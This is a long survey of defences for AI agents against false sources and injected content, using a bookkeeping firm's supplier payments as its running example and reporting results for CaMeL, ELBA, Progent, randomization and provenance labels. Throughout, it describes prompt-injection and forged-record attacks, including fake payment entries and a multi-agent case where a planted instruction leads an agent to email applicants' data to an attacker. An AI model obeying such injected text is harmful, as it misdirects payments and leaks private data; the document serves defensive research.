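A source's writing style is a weak guide to its honesty, though it is the easiest thing to check. The credibility ratings that Chen and colleagues collected were higher for writing with features such as citations, measured language and admitted uncertainty, all of which a careful liar could supply. Schlichtkrull cites research in which human experts did no better than chance at detecting deception from surface form alone.

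He favours a background check, in which the agent runs a second search for what others have written about the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources language models believe when equally plausible claims conflict, distinguishes presumed from reputed credibility. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions about a source, and reputed credibility comes from third-party reports. A background check gives the agent evidence of reputed credibility, so it doesn't have to rely on assumptions alone.

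Agents already prefer some sources to others. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the pages agents cited came from domains ranked higher on Tranco, a list of popular websites, than their search results as a whole. It treats a high Tranco rank as a sign of authority, but a domain's popularity is a poor guide to its individual pages. GitHub and eBay are both very popular, yet strangers have posted malicious projects on GitHub and fake listings on eBay. A small, honest supplier's website would rank far below both.

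*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates cited pages on eight measures, including factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness and accountability. It covers 3,996 sources cited by eight language models, Google Search and three AI search tools. Some of the measures would be easier to fake than others, since anyone can make a page look clear and recent.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) instead treats agents' favouritism towards certain sources as something to reduce. Both concerns are reasonable, because an agent that ignored sources would lose a useful defence against lies, while one that always preferred well-known names would treat new companies unfairly and be easy to fool with a faked name.

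A good reputation also has limits as evidence. Schlichtkrull notes that financial fraudsters often pose as a trustworthy organisation, or build up a reputation before exploiting it, and that fact-checking does not easily catch either. He suggests that researchers treat estimating the risk of trusting a source as a separate task. The furniture supplier's ten years of correct invoices are good evidence about the supplier, but they also give a fraudster a reason to use its name.

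### Deciding without enough evidence

If a colleague calls the supplier and nobody answers, the firm has no evidence for or against the new account. Schlichtkrull stresses that agents need a defined behaviour for this situation and for when the evidence conflicts. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that many fact-checking researchers use, has a verdict for each situation. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) lists the four verdicts as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking.

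Missing evidence counts against a claim only if the agent would expect to find evidence were the claim true. If two large banks had merged, there would be news reports, so finding none would be suspicious. Finding no web page about a small supplier's new account is not evidence either way.

Whether to pay in the meantime depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the notice is fraudulent, x the amount of the payment, and d the cost of holding it until somebody reaches the supplier. If the firm can't recover a fraudulent payment, holding is cheaper on average when

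p × x > d

If delaying a €950 payment would cost the firm €20 in late fees and goodwill, it should hold the payment when the chance of fraud is above 20/950, or about 2%. Nobody knows the true chance, but the firm would have to be very sure the notice of new bank details is genuine to pay before calling the supplier. The agent should hold this invoice, leave the old details on file and pay the other suppliers. If the supplier answers on Monday but gives a different account number from the one in the notice, the firm should keep holding the payment until it knows which number is right.

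Fact-checking software is bad at recognising when evidence is missing or conflicting. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* that no system in a 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on the verdicts for these cases. The firm therefore shouldn't rely on a model to notice missing evidence. It can hold payments by default and release one only when there is positive evidence for the new account.

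*LOYAL AGENTS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this decision by giving models a user's constraints and a set of evidence the user had authorised, then adding manipulated material. Claude Opus 4.8 still made the correct decision in 87.9% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84.1%. A prompt about loyalty to the user did not improve either figure. Training did more for small models, raising Marin-8B from 51.6% to 80.5%. Some of the remaining errors may not be due to manipulation, because trained models also reasoned badly about genuine evidence.

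The test measures whether a decision rests on authorised evidence, not whether outside claims are true, and the manipulated material never contains anything the agent needs. This is a limitation when suppliers change their bank details, because a bookkeeping agent that trusted only the supplier list could do well on the test by ignoring every notice of a new account, including genuine ones.

### Explaining the decision

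The owner needs to know what the agent believed and why. The owner can decide what to do next if the agent reports that it held €950 because the account differed from the supplier list, and that nobody answered the number on file, but not if it reports only that it was "unable to verify" the invoice. Schlichtkrull cites a study in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on AI, provided they were easy to understand. He also notes that researchers have done little work on explaining why a system judged a source unreliable.

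The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) cites evidence that warning labels made people less likely to believe and share false claims, even if they strongly distrusted fact-checkers. For a payment, the explanation should show the evidence itself, such as the number the colleague called and the time of the call.

### Models given a correct refutation

Schlichtkrull tested whether this kind of information protects models, using the same 19 models and 60 false documents as in his undefended test. For each document he prepared a sentence refuting it and a critical description of its source, then added one or both to the prompt. The table shows the share of false documents that seven of the models passed on to the user.

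| Model | No defence | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini-high | 85.0% | 58.3% | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0% | 21.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

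Across all 19 models, the average fell from about 88% to 39% with a fact-check, 15% with a source warning and 5% with both. The source warning worked better than the fact-check on every model. It may cast doubt on the whole document, whereas a one-sentence refutation leaves the rest unchallenged. The prompt also labelled it a "warning", which is a strong hint.

Instructions about sources helped models use fact-checks. When given a fact-check, Grok 3 relayed 46.7% of the documents under a plain prompt and 23.3% under its official prompt. The rate rose to about a third when Schlichtkrull deleted the official prompt's advice not to trust sources blindly. That advice changed the rate by roughly ten percentage points with a fact-check but only five without one.

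These are large effects, but Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations himself, and they were all correct. The experiment measures whether a model uses good evidence, not whether it can find any. The prompt also introduced the evidence with the word "However", which signals to the model that something is wrong with the document.

The experiment also doesn't show how often the defences would make a model reject something true, because neither the paper nor its appendices include a test with true documents. A model that answered no whenever it saw a warning would have scored a perfect 0%. Testing true documents with mistaken warnings would show whether Llama 3.1 8B weighed the evidence well or simply reacted to the warning. A dishonest competitor could post false warnings about the furniture supplier, and an agent that believed every warning would then stop paying an honest company.

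A rough calculation shows how much finding the evidence matters. Let f be the share of false documents for which the agent finds a correct refutation, and suppose that a failed search leaves the model no better or worse off. Then

share passed on = f × (rate with a fact-check) + (1 − f) × (rate without one)

If f were 65%, GPT-4.1 would pass on 0.65 × 45.0% + 0.35 × 90.0%, or about 61% of the documents, compared with 45.0% in the experiment. If each successful search also produced a source warning, the warning rate would be about 36% instead of 6.7%. These figures could be too optimistic, because a bad search may turn up pages that support the lie.

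### How accurate fact-checking systems are

Schlichtkrull warns that the best systems verified only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. That figure comes from the 2024 competition described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The competition counted a claim as correctly verified only if the system gave both the right verdict and adequate evidence.

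Systems score higher when only their verdicts are graded. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that two systems that retrieve evidence, InFact and HerO, gave the right verdict on 72.4% and 75.2% of AVeriTeC's development claims, compared with 53.2% for GPT-4o without any evidence. InFact also runs on GPT-4o, so retrieval and the rest of its pipeline seem to have added about 19 percentage points.

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a winning score of 33.17%. This score isn't comparable with those from the previous year, so it doesn't mean that fact-checking got worse. The organisers changed how they scored evidence and now required open models that could run on a single graphics processor and return a verdict within a minute. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, lists scores under both methods. The winner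 got 0.33 under the new method and 0.41 under the old one. The organisers' baseline system got 0.20 under the new method but 0.50 under the old one, which was higher than any competitor's score.

Newer studies suggest accuracy depends heavily on the subject. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine models, including the two best systems from 2025, on four collections of claims. The 2025 runner-up was right about 70% of expert-written scientific claims but only 45% of climate claims checked against Wikipedia. On climate claims from social media, simple models that read only the claim beat both 2025 systems, partly because poor evidence misled the systems that used it. The wording of those claims may also have given away the answers, so the result does not justify checking claims without evidence.

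Replacing the evidence that the systems had found with correct evidence raised accuracy by 14–22 percentage points. Pavlíček and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested the nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, a small open model, on 293 claims. Its accuracy fell by 17–29 points when it had to search full collections of Wikipedia pages or archived web documents instead of a small store of relevant evidence. Schlichtkrull's experiment leaves out this loss.

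Even with good evidence, the model sometimes gave the wrong verdict. With the small stores, it was right on 74–81% of the Wikipedia claims and 65% of the AVeriTeC claims. Calling every AVeriTeC claim false would have scored 66%. In one case, the claim was that Labor Day could not honour what workers had contributed to the country. The system found a sentence showing that the holiday does honour this, and the model correctly reasoned that the sentence refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

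Such rules lowered accuracy on the AVeriTeC claims by six points because they also overturned correct verdicts. They might still be worth having before a payment, since a mistaken "supported" can send the money to a criminal, which is worse than the delayed invoice caused by a mistaken "not enough information". An accuracy score counts the two errors equally.

Most of these figures come from small open models or systems built in 2024 and 2025. The strongest models of 2026, with a search engine and no time limit, would probably do better, but it is unclear by how much. The competitions also test public claims that have evidence somewhere on the web. For a supplier's account number, a phone call to the right person is probably much more reliable than any of these systems.

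### Sources that only look independent

Three search results that agree may come from three independent sources or, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues, from one author. An agent's memory can record which entries came from the same document, but web pages have no similar record of a shared source.

Even a modest chance of a common author makes agreement much less valuable. Take sources that are each wrong 10% of the time, as before, and let c be the probability that the same person wrote all three pages. The chance that all three are wrong is then

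c × 0.1 + (1 − c) × 0.1³

If c is 20%, this is about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the figure for pages that are certainly independent. A fourth page with the same chance of a common author would lower it only to 2.0%. The agent would learn more from one source that whoever wrote the pages could not also have written, such as an official company register or, for the DeBank imitation, the real company's site.

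Schlichtkrull describes a technique that stops planted pages from obscuring honest ones when an agent reads the top k search results. If an attacker has planted k′ of those results, and k′ is smaller than k, the attacker can't obscure the information in the other k − k′. But the agent may still base its answer on the planted pages. If eight of ten results repeat a false claim, the model has to favour the two that disagree to answer correctly, and Schlichtkrull notes that models are prone to favour whatever information is most available. He adds that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together.

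Attackers can also plant false evidence where fact-checking systems look, or word a claim to fool a popular system. Schlichtkrull acknowledges both risks and advises caution about letting even fact-checking agents make payments. Detailed explanations may make such attacks easier, because publishing the questions a system asked to reach a verdict reveals which answers to plant.

### New events, delay and cost

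Some true claims have no evidence yet. After an earthquake, a user may ask an agent to donate at once to a relief appeal launched that morning. Schlichtkrull cites advice from the US Federal Trade Commission to find out who is behind a campaign and to search for other uses of its photographs, both of which he considers weak points of current fact-checking systems. Researchers have begun to work on images, and *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) covers a competition in checking claims that combine images and text. Until such systems are reliable, an agent could suggest an established charity that works in the same region, so that the user can help quickly without relying on the new appeal.

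Checking also takes time. Entries in the 2025 competition needed between 7 and 54 seconds per claim, and the winner was the slowest. If the bookkeeping firm received 40 invoices a week with five claims in each, checking every claim at the winner's speed would take three hours. Checking only two changed account numbers would take less than two minutes, plus time for the phone calls.

More searching does not necessarily help. Pavlíček and colleagues tried several methods that let the model decide what to look for next. With the small stores of evidence, these methods needed roughly two to nine times as many model calls as a single search and did not consistently improve accuracy. With the full collections, where extra searches had more to find, none of the methods they tried made up for the loss.

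Reputation checks also harm some honest suppliers. Schlichtkrull warns that automated judgements of credibility can inherit biases from the data and search engines behind them, and can systematically exclude some people. A one-person business that opened last month has hardly any online record, so an agent that relied on reputation would hold its invoices more often than a large company's, even if both were equally honest.

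## Trusted metadata and provenance tracking

An agent can't check everything it reads against outside evidence, so it has to take some facts as given. The bookkeeping agent should be able to rely on who sent an email, for example, and on where an account number came from. Metadata deserves this trust only if it meets two conditions:

- **Outsiders cannot write it.** The value comes from a component that the attacker doesn't control, such as the mail service.
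- **The model cannot mistake outside text for it.** Nothing that an attacker writes elsewhere can pass for the value.

A model can read metadata correctly and still be fooled if an attacker wrote it. Manifold Security fooled a code reviewer this way by choosing the name in Git's author field. A model can also identify the wrong source when the attacker cannot change the metadata. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the attacker could not write to an email's sender field, but ChatGPT and Claude named a forged sender because the message body imitated a second email.

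A Discord account's permanent ID can meet both conditions, but only if ordinary software compares it with the owner's ID. If the model makes the comparison, an attacker might pass the check by typing an imitation of the ID into a message.

### Unpredictable identifiers

One way to expose an imitation is to put something in the genuine metadata that an attacker can't predict. Choi and colleagues call this randomization. For a tool result in JSON, it has four steps:

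1. The agent's software generates a short random code, called a nonce, after the attacker has already written their text.
2. It adds the code to the name of every field, so that "name" becomes something like "name_f7x9k2".
3. An extra prompt tells the model to trust only fields that carry the right code.
4. The model reads the result. A forged record in the body of an email lacks the code, so the model should treat it as ordinary text.

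On web pages, random codes replace the numbers that identify buttons and other items. Choi and colleagues used six-character codes. If each character is a lower-case letter or a digit, there are 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, possible codes.

Randomization worked very well on isolated questions. On JSON data, it cut the attack success rate from 31.3–43.3% to 0–3.0% across six models. On web pages, 33.3–100% of attacks succeeded against undefended models, but with randomization none did unless the attacker had the right code. Most models answered ordinary questions about as well as before, although Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on JSON fell from 81.2% to 74.1%.

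The researchers also tested what happens when the attacker knows the code. On JSON, the attack success rate stayed at or below 3.0%, for reasons that are unclear. On web pages, it rose to 60–100%, and four of the six models did worse than with no defence. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 33.3% undefended to 73.3%. A matching random code may look more convincing than a matching "3", though the web tests were small. Software should therefore generate new codes each time and keep them away from anyone who can write to the page.

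Randomization needs field names or identifiers to attach the codes to, so it does not work for loosely structured formats such as Markdown, which many tools return.

### Fake items in a list

Randomization did much less well in the full agent test on GPT-5.2. Of the 108 agent data injection attacks, 53 succeeded without a defence and 31 succeeded with randomization.

The surviving attacks added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. Suppose the owner asks how much the firm has paid a caterer this month, and the bank's records show three payments of €300. An attacker has made the reference line of one payment look like a fourth payment, of €600. The fake payment carries no valid code, but the model adds up everything that looks like a payment rather than looking for a particular field, so it answers €1,500 instead of €900.

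Attacks that needed the model to read a specific field, such as the sender of an email, did fail. The difference suggests that having a program compute totals and counts would be a simple remedy. A parser would find three payments in the bank's records, however the reference lines were worded.

### Stripping structural characters

Sanitization removes the characters that an attacker could use to imitate a record. The software identifies the fields that outsiders can write to, deletes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from them, and passes the remaining text to the model.

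A defence against SQL injection has to handle only a few special characters. A language model may treat many other characters as the boundary of a record, so sanitization has to delete far more of them, including from legitimate text.

On JSON, sanitization cut the attack success rate to 0–3.0%, about as low as randomization did. But the share of ordinary questions that models answered correctly fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%. On web pages, that share fell from 97.8–100% to 67.2–80.6%, and up to 26.7% of attacks still succeeded. Choi and colleagues attribute the loss to sanitization damaging web addresses, file paths and other structured content that the tasks needed. They consider sanitization impractical, which seems right for an agent that has to open links to invoices. It may still suit a field that should contain only a plain name or number.

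### Labels that stay with the data

Random codes and character stripping only help the model read a tool result correctly. If the model accepts a false account number from an email, it can still use that number in a payment as it would a genuine one.

A provenance label records where a value came from, and the agent's software copies it to everything that depends on that value. Security researchers call this data-flow tracking or information-flow control. It works like this:

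1. The software labels each piece of data when it arrives, for example as "from the owner", "from the supplier list" or "from an email".
2. When the agent combines, shortens or extracts data, the software gives the result the least trusted label among its inputs.
3. Before an action, the software compares the labels on its arguments with a policy, and blocks the action if they don't meet it.

The rule for combining data is

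label(result) = least trusted of label(input 1), …, label(input n)

Labels can record confidentiality as well as trust. A label on the supplier list might name who may read it, so the software can stop the agent from sending the list to anyone else.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a policy for payments. It calls a value "tainted" if it depends on untrusted data:

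agent sends money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted)

The bookkeeping firm should apply this rule to account numbers, which should not come from an email, but not to amounts. The amount has to come from the supplier's invoice, so the full rule would block every payment. The firm would have to accept a tainted amount and rely on its payment limit to cap any loss.

A value can also influence a payment without appearing in it. If the agent pays only the invoices marked "overdue", that label determines whether the payment happens, even if the account number comes from the supplier list. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. If a system ignores implicit flows, outsiders can influence which permitted action the agent takes. Tracking them means treating many more actions as tainted.

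### Separating the planner from the reader

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It combines labels with an older idea from Simon Willison, who proposed splitting an agent between a model that plans and a model that reads untrusted text. Applied to the Friday payments, CaMeL works as follows:

1. The planning model reads the owner's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the emails. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
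2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as the amount on an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, and carries the labels forward.
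5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. As in other plan-then-execute designs, the invoice can't add a step to the plan, but it can supply a bad value. If it contains an attacker's account number, a correct plan sends the money to that account.

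Labels are meant to catch this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label, so a policy can block anything sent to it. Nikolaou and colleagues are stricter and treat the quarantined model's output as less trusted than the outside text it came from, perhaps because the model can add its own mistakes.

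Under this cautious approach, if the quarantined model reads a whole email and reports the sender, its answer inherits the message body's untrusted label even when the answer is correct. The firm would do better to have the program take the sender directly from the mail service's field, which would keep its trusted label.

Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees also depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. If the bookkeeping firm writes a policy for its bank transfer tool but not for the tool that edits its supplier list, an attacker can change a supplier's account number and receive the next payment.

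### Results on a full agent

In a July 2026 study, Choi and colleagues tested three versions of CaMeL and randomization against their 108 attacks, all on GPT-5.2. The counts in the table were calculated from the reported percentages.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 108 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 49.1% |
| Randomization | 31 | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 27 | 25.0% |
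| CaMeL, normal mode | 25 | 23.1% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0 | 0% |

Without policies, CaMeL still separates its two models but does not check labels. This separation alone stopped about half of the attacks that had worked before. In the rest, the forged records led the quarantined model to extract the wrong value, which the program then used.

Normal mode should have caught many of these, but a bug removed the label from any value that the quarantined model extracted from a tool's result, so the policies treated the value as safe. The 23.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well normal mode would work with its labels intact. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

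Strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows, stopped every attack. The design is a better reason for confidence than the sample of 108, because software enforces the policy even when an attack misleads the model. But this protects only the actions the policies cover, so Choi and colleagues had to extend CaMeL's policies to catch unsafe data in the agent's final answer.

The undefended agent completed 83 of its 96 ordinary tasks (86.5%), the agent with randomization 80 (83.3%), and the agent with strict tracking 35 (36.5%). Randomization prevented 22 attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by three, while strict tracking prevented all 53 attacks and reduced it by 48. Few firms would accept an assistant that fails at nearly two thirds of its work, but they might accept strict tracking for payments alone.

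### Why labels spread

Labels cause problems mainly because they accumulate, which is known as label creep. One untrusted email taints the summary the agent writes from it, then the reply based on the summary, and then any decision based on the reply. Eventually the policy blocks actions that no attacker has meaningfully influenced.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how far system design can limit the spread of sensitive labels. They simulated teams of 5 to 20 agents, without any language model, and measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Teams whose agents could communicate directly spread labels less than teams that routed messages through intermediaries. In one test with five agents, the share was about five percentage points higher with a central coordinator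 than with the ideal layout. Adding agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also lowered the share.

None of these measures stopped the spread, and the number of connections to monitor grew up to quadratically with team size. The simulation counts affected tool calls, not failed tasks, so it doesn't show how much work the agents would have lost. It still supports the conclusion that a practical system needs a controlled way to relax a label.

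*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification lets restricted data out. If a colleague phones the furniture supplier and confirms its new account number, the firm can endorse the number and add it to the supplier list. If the software automatically endorsed numbers from any convincing email, the label would offer no protection.

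### Later attempts to reduce the cost

Stronger models seem to lose less under these restrictions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial tasks that a coordinating agent divides among specialists. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, and stronger models are presumably better at this because they program better. The researchers also had to add a full description of each tool's output format, which a developer needs to do only once.

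These figures don't count the ordinary tasks that agents fail because of the policies themselves. SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, checks the labels throughout a plan before running any of it. Turning on the label checks cut the agent's completion rate on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% and reduced the success rate of injected instructions to zero. Most of the lost tasks involved passing outside data to a protected action, which many users want an agent to do.

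Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, reduced this drawback with a system called ELBA. CaMeL fixes its plan before reading anything, while an ELBA agent can read data and then decide what to do next. Whenever part of the agent reads untrusted data, the software restricts that part to the tools that the policy allows after such a reading.

The table shows how many of the 21 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo's Slack workplace each system completed. CaMeL ran in strict mode.

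| Model | CaMeL with policies | ELBA with policies | CaMeL without policies | ELBA without policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 14 |

With policies on, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL, though still fewer than half. Its total running time was about three times CaMeL's because it calls the model more often. The two systems used different policies, so some of the gain may come from better policies rather than the more flexible design.

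Both systems resisted every injected instruction in the standard test even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues created a harder one. They simulated a completely fooled model by forcing the part of ELBA that read an attack to carry it out. All 735 attacks failed for each model with policies on, while between 114 and 310 succeeded without them. This is good evidence that the policies don't depend on the model's judgement, but Zhou and colleagues tested only injected instructions, not forged records.

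When a policy blocks an action, most systems abort, but *APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue. It completed 64.2–91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. APPA was tested on different tasks and policies from ELBA and CaMeL, so its higher completion rate doesn't mean it would outperform them on the same tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should be allowed to revise a blocked plan. CaMeLoT, which adds a check of the whole plan to CaMeL, sends the planning model a description of the policy violation and prompts it to repair the plan. SPA allows only one attempt, because Girrens and Wang worry that a model could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes the check. Allowing repairs should let more legitimate tasks finish and is reasonably safe if the policy is complete, but if the policy has gaps, repeated attempts make it more likely that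 an unsafe plan will pass.

A bookkeeping agent may lose less than these benchmarks suggest, because it repeats a few kinds of task and the owner can write precise rules for them. AgentDojo covers a wider range of tasks, from chat to travel bookings.

### When one agent instructs another

Labels are also easy to lose when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the same information to an outside address.

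The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data and did not change their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Each agent followed its own rules. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to the next.

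Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and a separate channel for data with its labels attached. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, injected instructions succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, the second channel reduced task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

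The 0.2% rate shows that the leak was rare in this benchmark, but all the remaining successful attacks came through it. An attacker who knew that a firm's agents passed summaries to each other would target it. SPA applies the same principle to stored results, which keep their labels when a later task retrieves them.

### Signatures and proof of origin

A label records which component supplied a value, but it can't show whether an outside party is who it claims to be. A digital signature can help with this. The signer uses a private key to produce a code from the content, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the content. If the content changes, the check fails.

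Email has used signatures for years under a standard called DKIM. The sending domain's server signs a message, and the receiving server looks up that domain's public key to check the signature. A second standard, SPF, lists the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, and a third, DMARC, checks that the verified domain matches the visible sender address. Together they make it difficult to forge email from a real supplier's domain. They do not identify the person who typed the message, and a fraudster who owns a lookalike domain can send email from it that passes all three checks.

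A fraudster can put a forged record in a message and sign the whole message with their own domain, so a valid signature doesn't prove that a record inside it is genuine. The agent's software should therefore take the verified domain from the receiving server rather than from the model.

A publisher can sign a tool's name, description and parameters in the same way. The agent's software can then detect whether somebody else has altered them or is posing as the publisher. A signature doesn't prevent a rug pull, because the publisher can also sign a misleading new description.

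Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), do something similar for images, video and other files. A signed record attached to the file can list the device or program that made the file and any later edits. If the furniture supplier sends a photograph as proof of delivery, the record might show that it came from a camera and that nobody edited it, but it would not show whose chairs are in the picture. A missing record means little, since many genuine files have none and anyone can remove one.

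Agents need identities of their own when they act for people or for other agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes to identify an agent by its whole chain of delegation, such as from the owner to the bookkeeping agent to a payment agent. Each link can pass on only part of its authority, so what the last agent may do is

authority = permissions(owner) ∩ permissions(bookkeeping agent) ∩ permissions(payment agent)

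Cryptography ties these permissions to the chain, and they can expire. If the bookkeeping agent may pay up to €5,000, the payment agent can't exceed that limit even if a forged email convinces it that the owner has approved €8,000, but it could still send €4,900 to the wrong account.

This kind of identity is much less mature than email authentication. The 2026 proposal reports that its policy engine combined permissions correctly in every trial and took a few microseconds per decision, but it leaves testing the full system on a live agent benchmark to later work.

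### An authentic message with a false claim

All of these methods establish where something came from. He and Yu express the limit in a formula:

authenticated ⇏ true

Proof that somebody made a statement is not proof that it is correct. Four hypothetical frauds against the bookkeeping firm show where this matters. In each, the firm's software accepts account numbers only from the supplier list.

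| Fraud | Email signature | Sender's domain on the supplier list? | Effect of the rule on account numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger forges a second email inside a message | Valid for the stranger's domain | No | Blocks the false account |
| A fraudster writes from a lookalike domain | Valid for the lookalike domain | No | Blocks the false account |
| A criminal takes over the supplier's mailbox | Valid for the supplier's domain | Yes | Blocks the false account |
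| The supplier bills for chairs it never delivered | Valid for the supplier's domain | Yes | None, because the account is correct |

When a criminal hijacks a supplier's mailbox, the sender field still meets both conditions for trusted metadata, because the mail service filled it in and the model reads it correctly. An agent that changed an account number just because the request came from a verified supplier would send the money to the criminal, and its records would show a valid signature.

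The provenance label is more useful here than the signature. It shows that the new number arrived by email, and the firm can forbid account changes by email, whoever the sender is. This rule fails if the agent updates the supplier list from emails, because the false number then gets a trusted label.

The dishonest supplier defeats both. It writes from its own address, signs its own email and asks for payment into its own account, so every record of origin is accurate. To discover that 5 of the 25 chairs on the invoice never arrived, the firm needs a delivery record that the supplier did not write.

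## Validation steps before an action

A delivery record protects the bookkeeping firm only if somebody compares it with the invoice before the payment goes out. This comparison is a validation step, a check between the agent's decision and the action. Ideally, code performs it without relying on the model's reading of the text.

Suppose the agent has decided to pay €950 into an account number from an email. The payment software could compare the account number with the supplier list and refuse the transfer if it doesn't match, however the email is worded. Asking the model whether it is sure would be less reliable, because it would reread the same email and probably give the same answer. A second model with the same context is little better, as AlignmentCheck's results on forged records showed.

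The comparison helps only if the firm obtained the stored number independently of the email, so the agent must not update the supplier list from its inbox.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses this kind of check as a formal rule:

allow ⇔ (at least one permission applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (the check runs without error)

A validation check's guarantee holds only if the check's information matches reality and every consequential tool call passes through the check. The first condition fails if the agent can edit the supplier list that the check uses, and the second fails if a company card saved in the agent's browser lets it pay without going through the check.

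It therefore matters where the firm puts the check. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage servers, in which the system that carries out a change also enforces the rules on it. The rules still apply if an agent uses stolen credentials to get around its own software. Similarly, a payment limit set at the bank would hold even if the agent found another way to pay.

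### What each check catches

The examples in this table apply six common checks to the bookkeeping agent.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools and arguments | An order to email the supplier list to a stranger, or a false account number if the rule specifies the right one | A false value that the rule leaves open |
| Cumulative limit | A large bill split into small invoices | A single false invoice below the limit |
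| Fetching a fact again just before use | A price that changed after the first check | A source that was false both times |
| Confirmation through a separate channel | A forged sender, a lookalike domain or a hijacked mailbox | A dishonest supplier who confirms its own lie |
| Approval screen showing the real target | An account number that differs from the one on file | A false fact that the screen doesn't show |
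| Delay or reversal | Nothing by itself, but it gives people time to discover a fraud | A fraud that nobody notices in time |

### Progent and rules for tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for the task. Each rule names a tool and can restrict its arguments, for example by allowing messages only to Alice.
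2. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the call against the rules. Prohibitions override permissions, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose new rules.
4. A solver, which is a program that works out logical consequences, compares the old and new rules. New rules that allow nothing extra take effect automatically, and any others need approval.

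If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, an update is automatic when

A(new rules) ⊆ A(old rules)

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of injected instructions against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, every expansion of the rules was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of proposed updates needed approval, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

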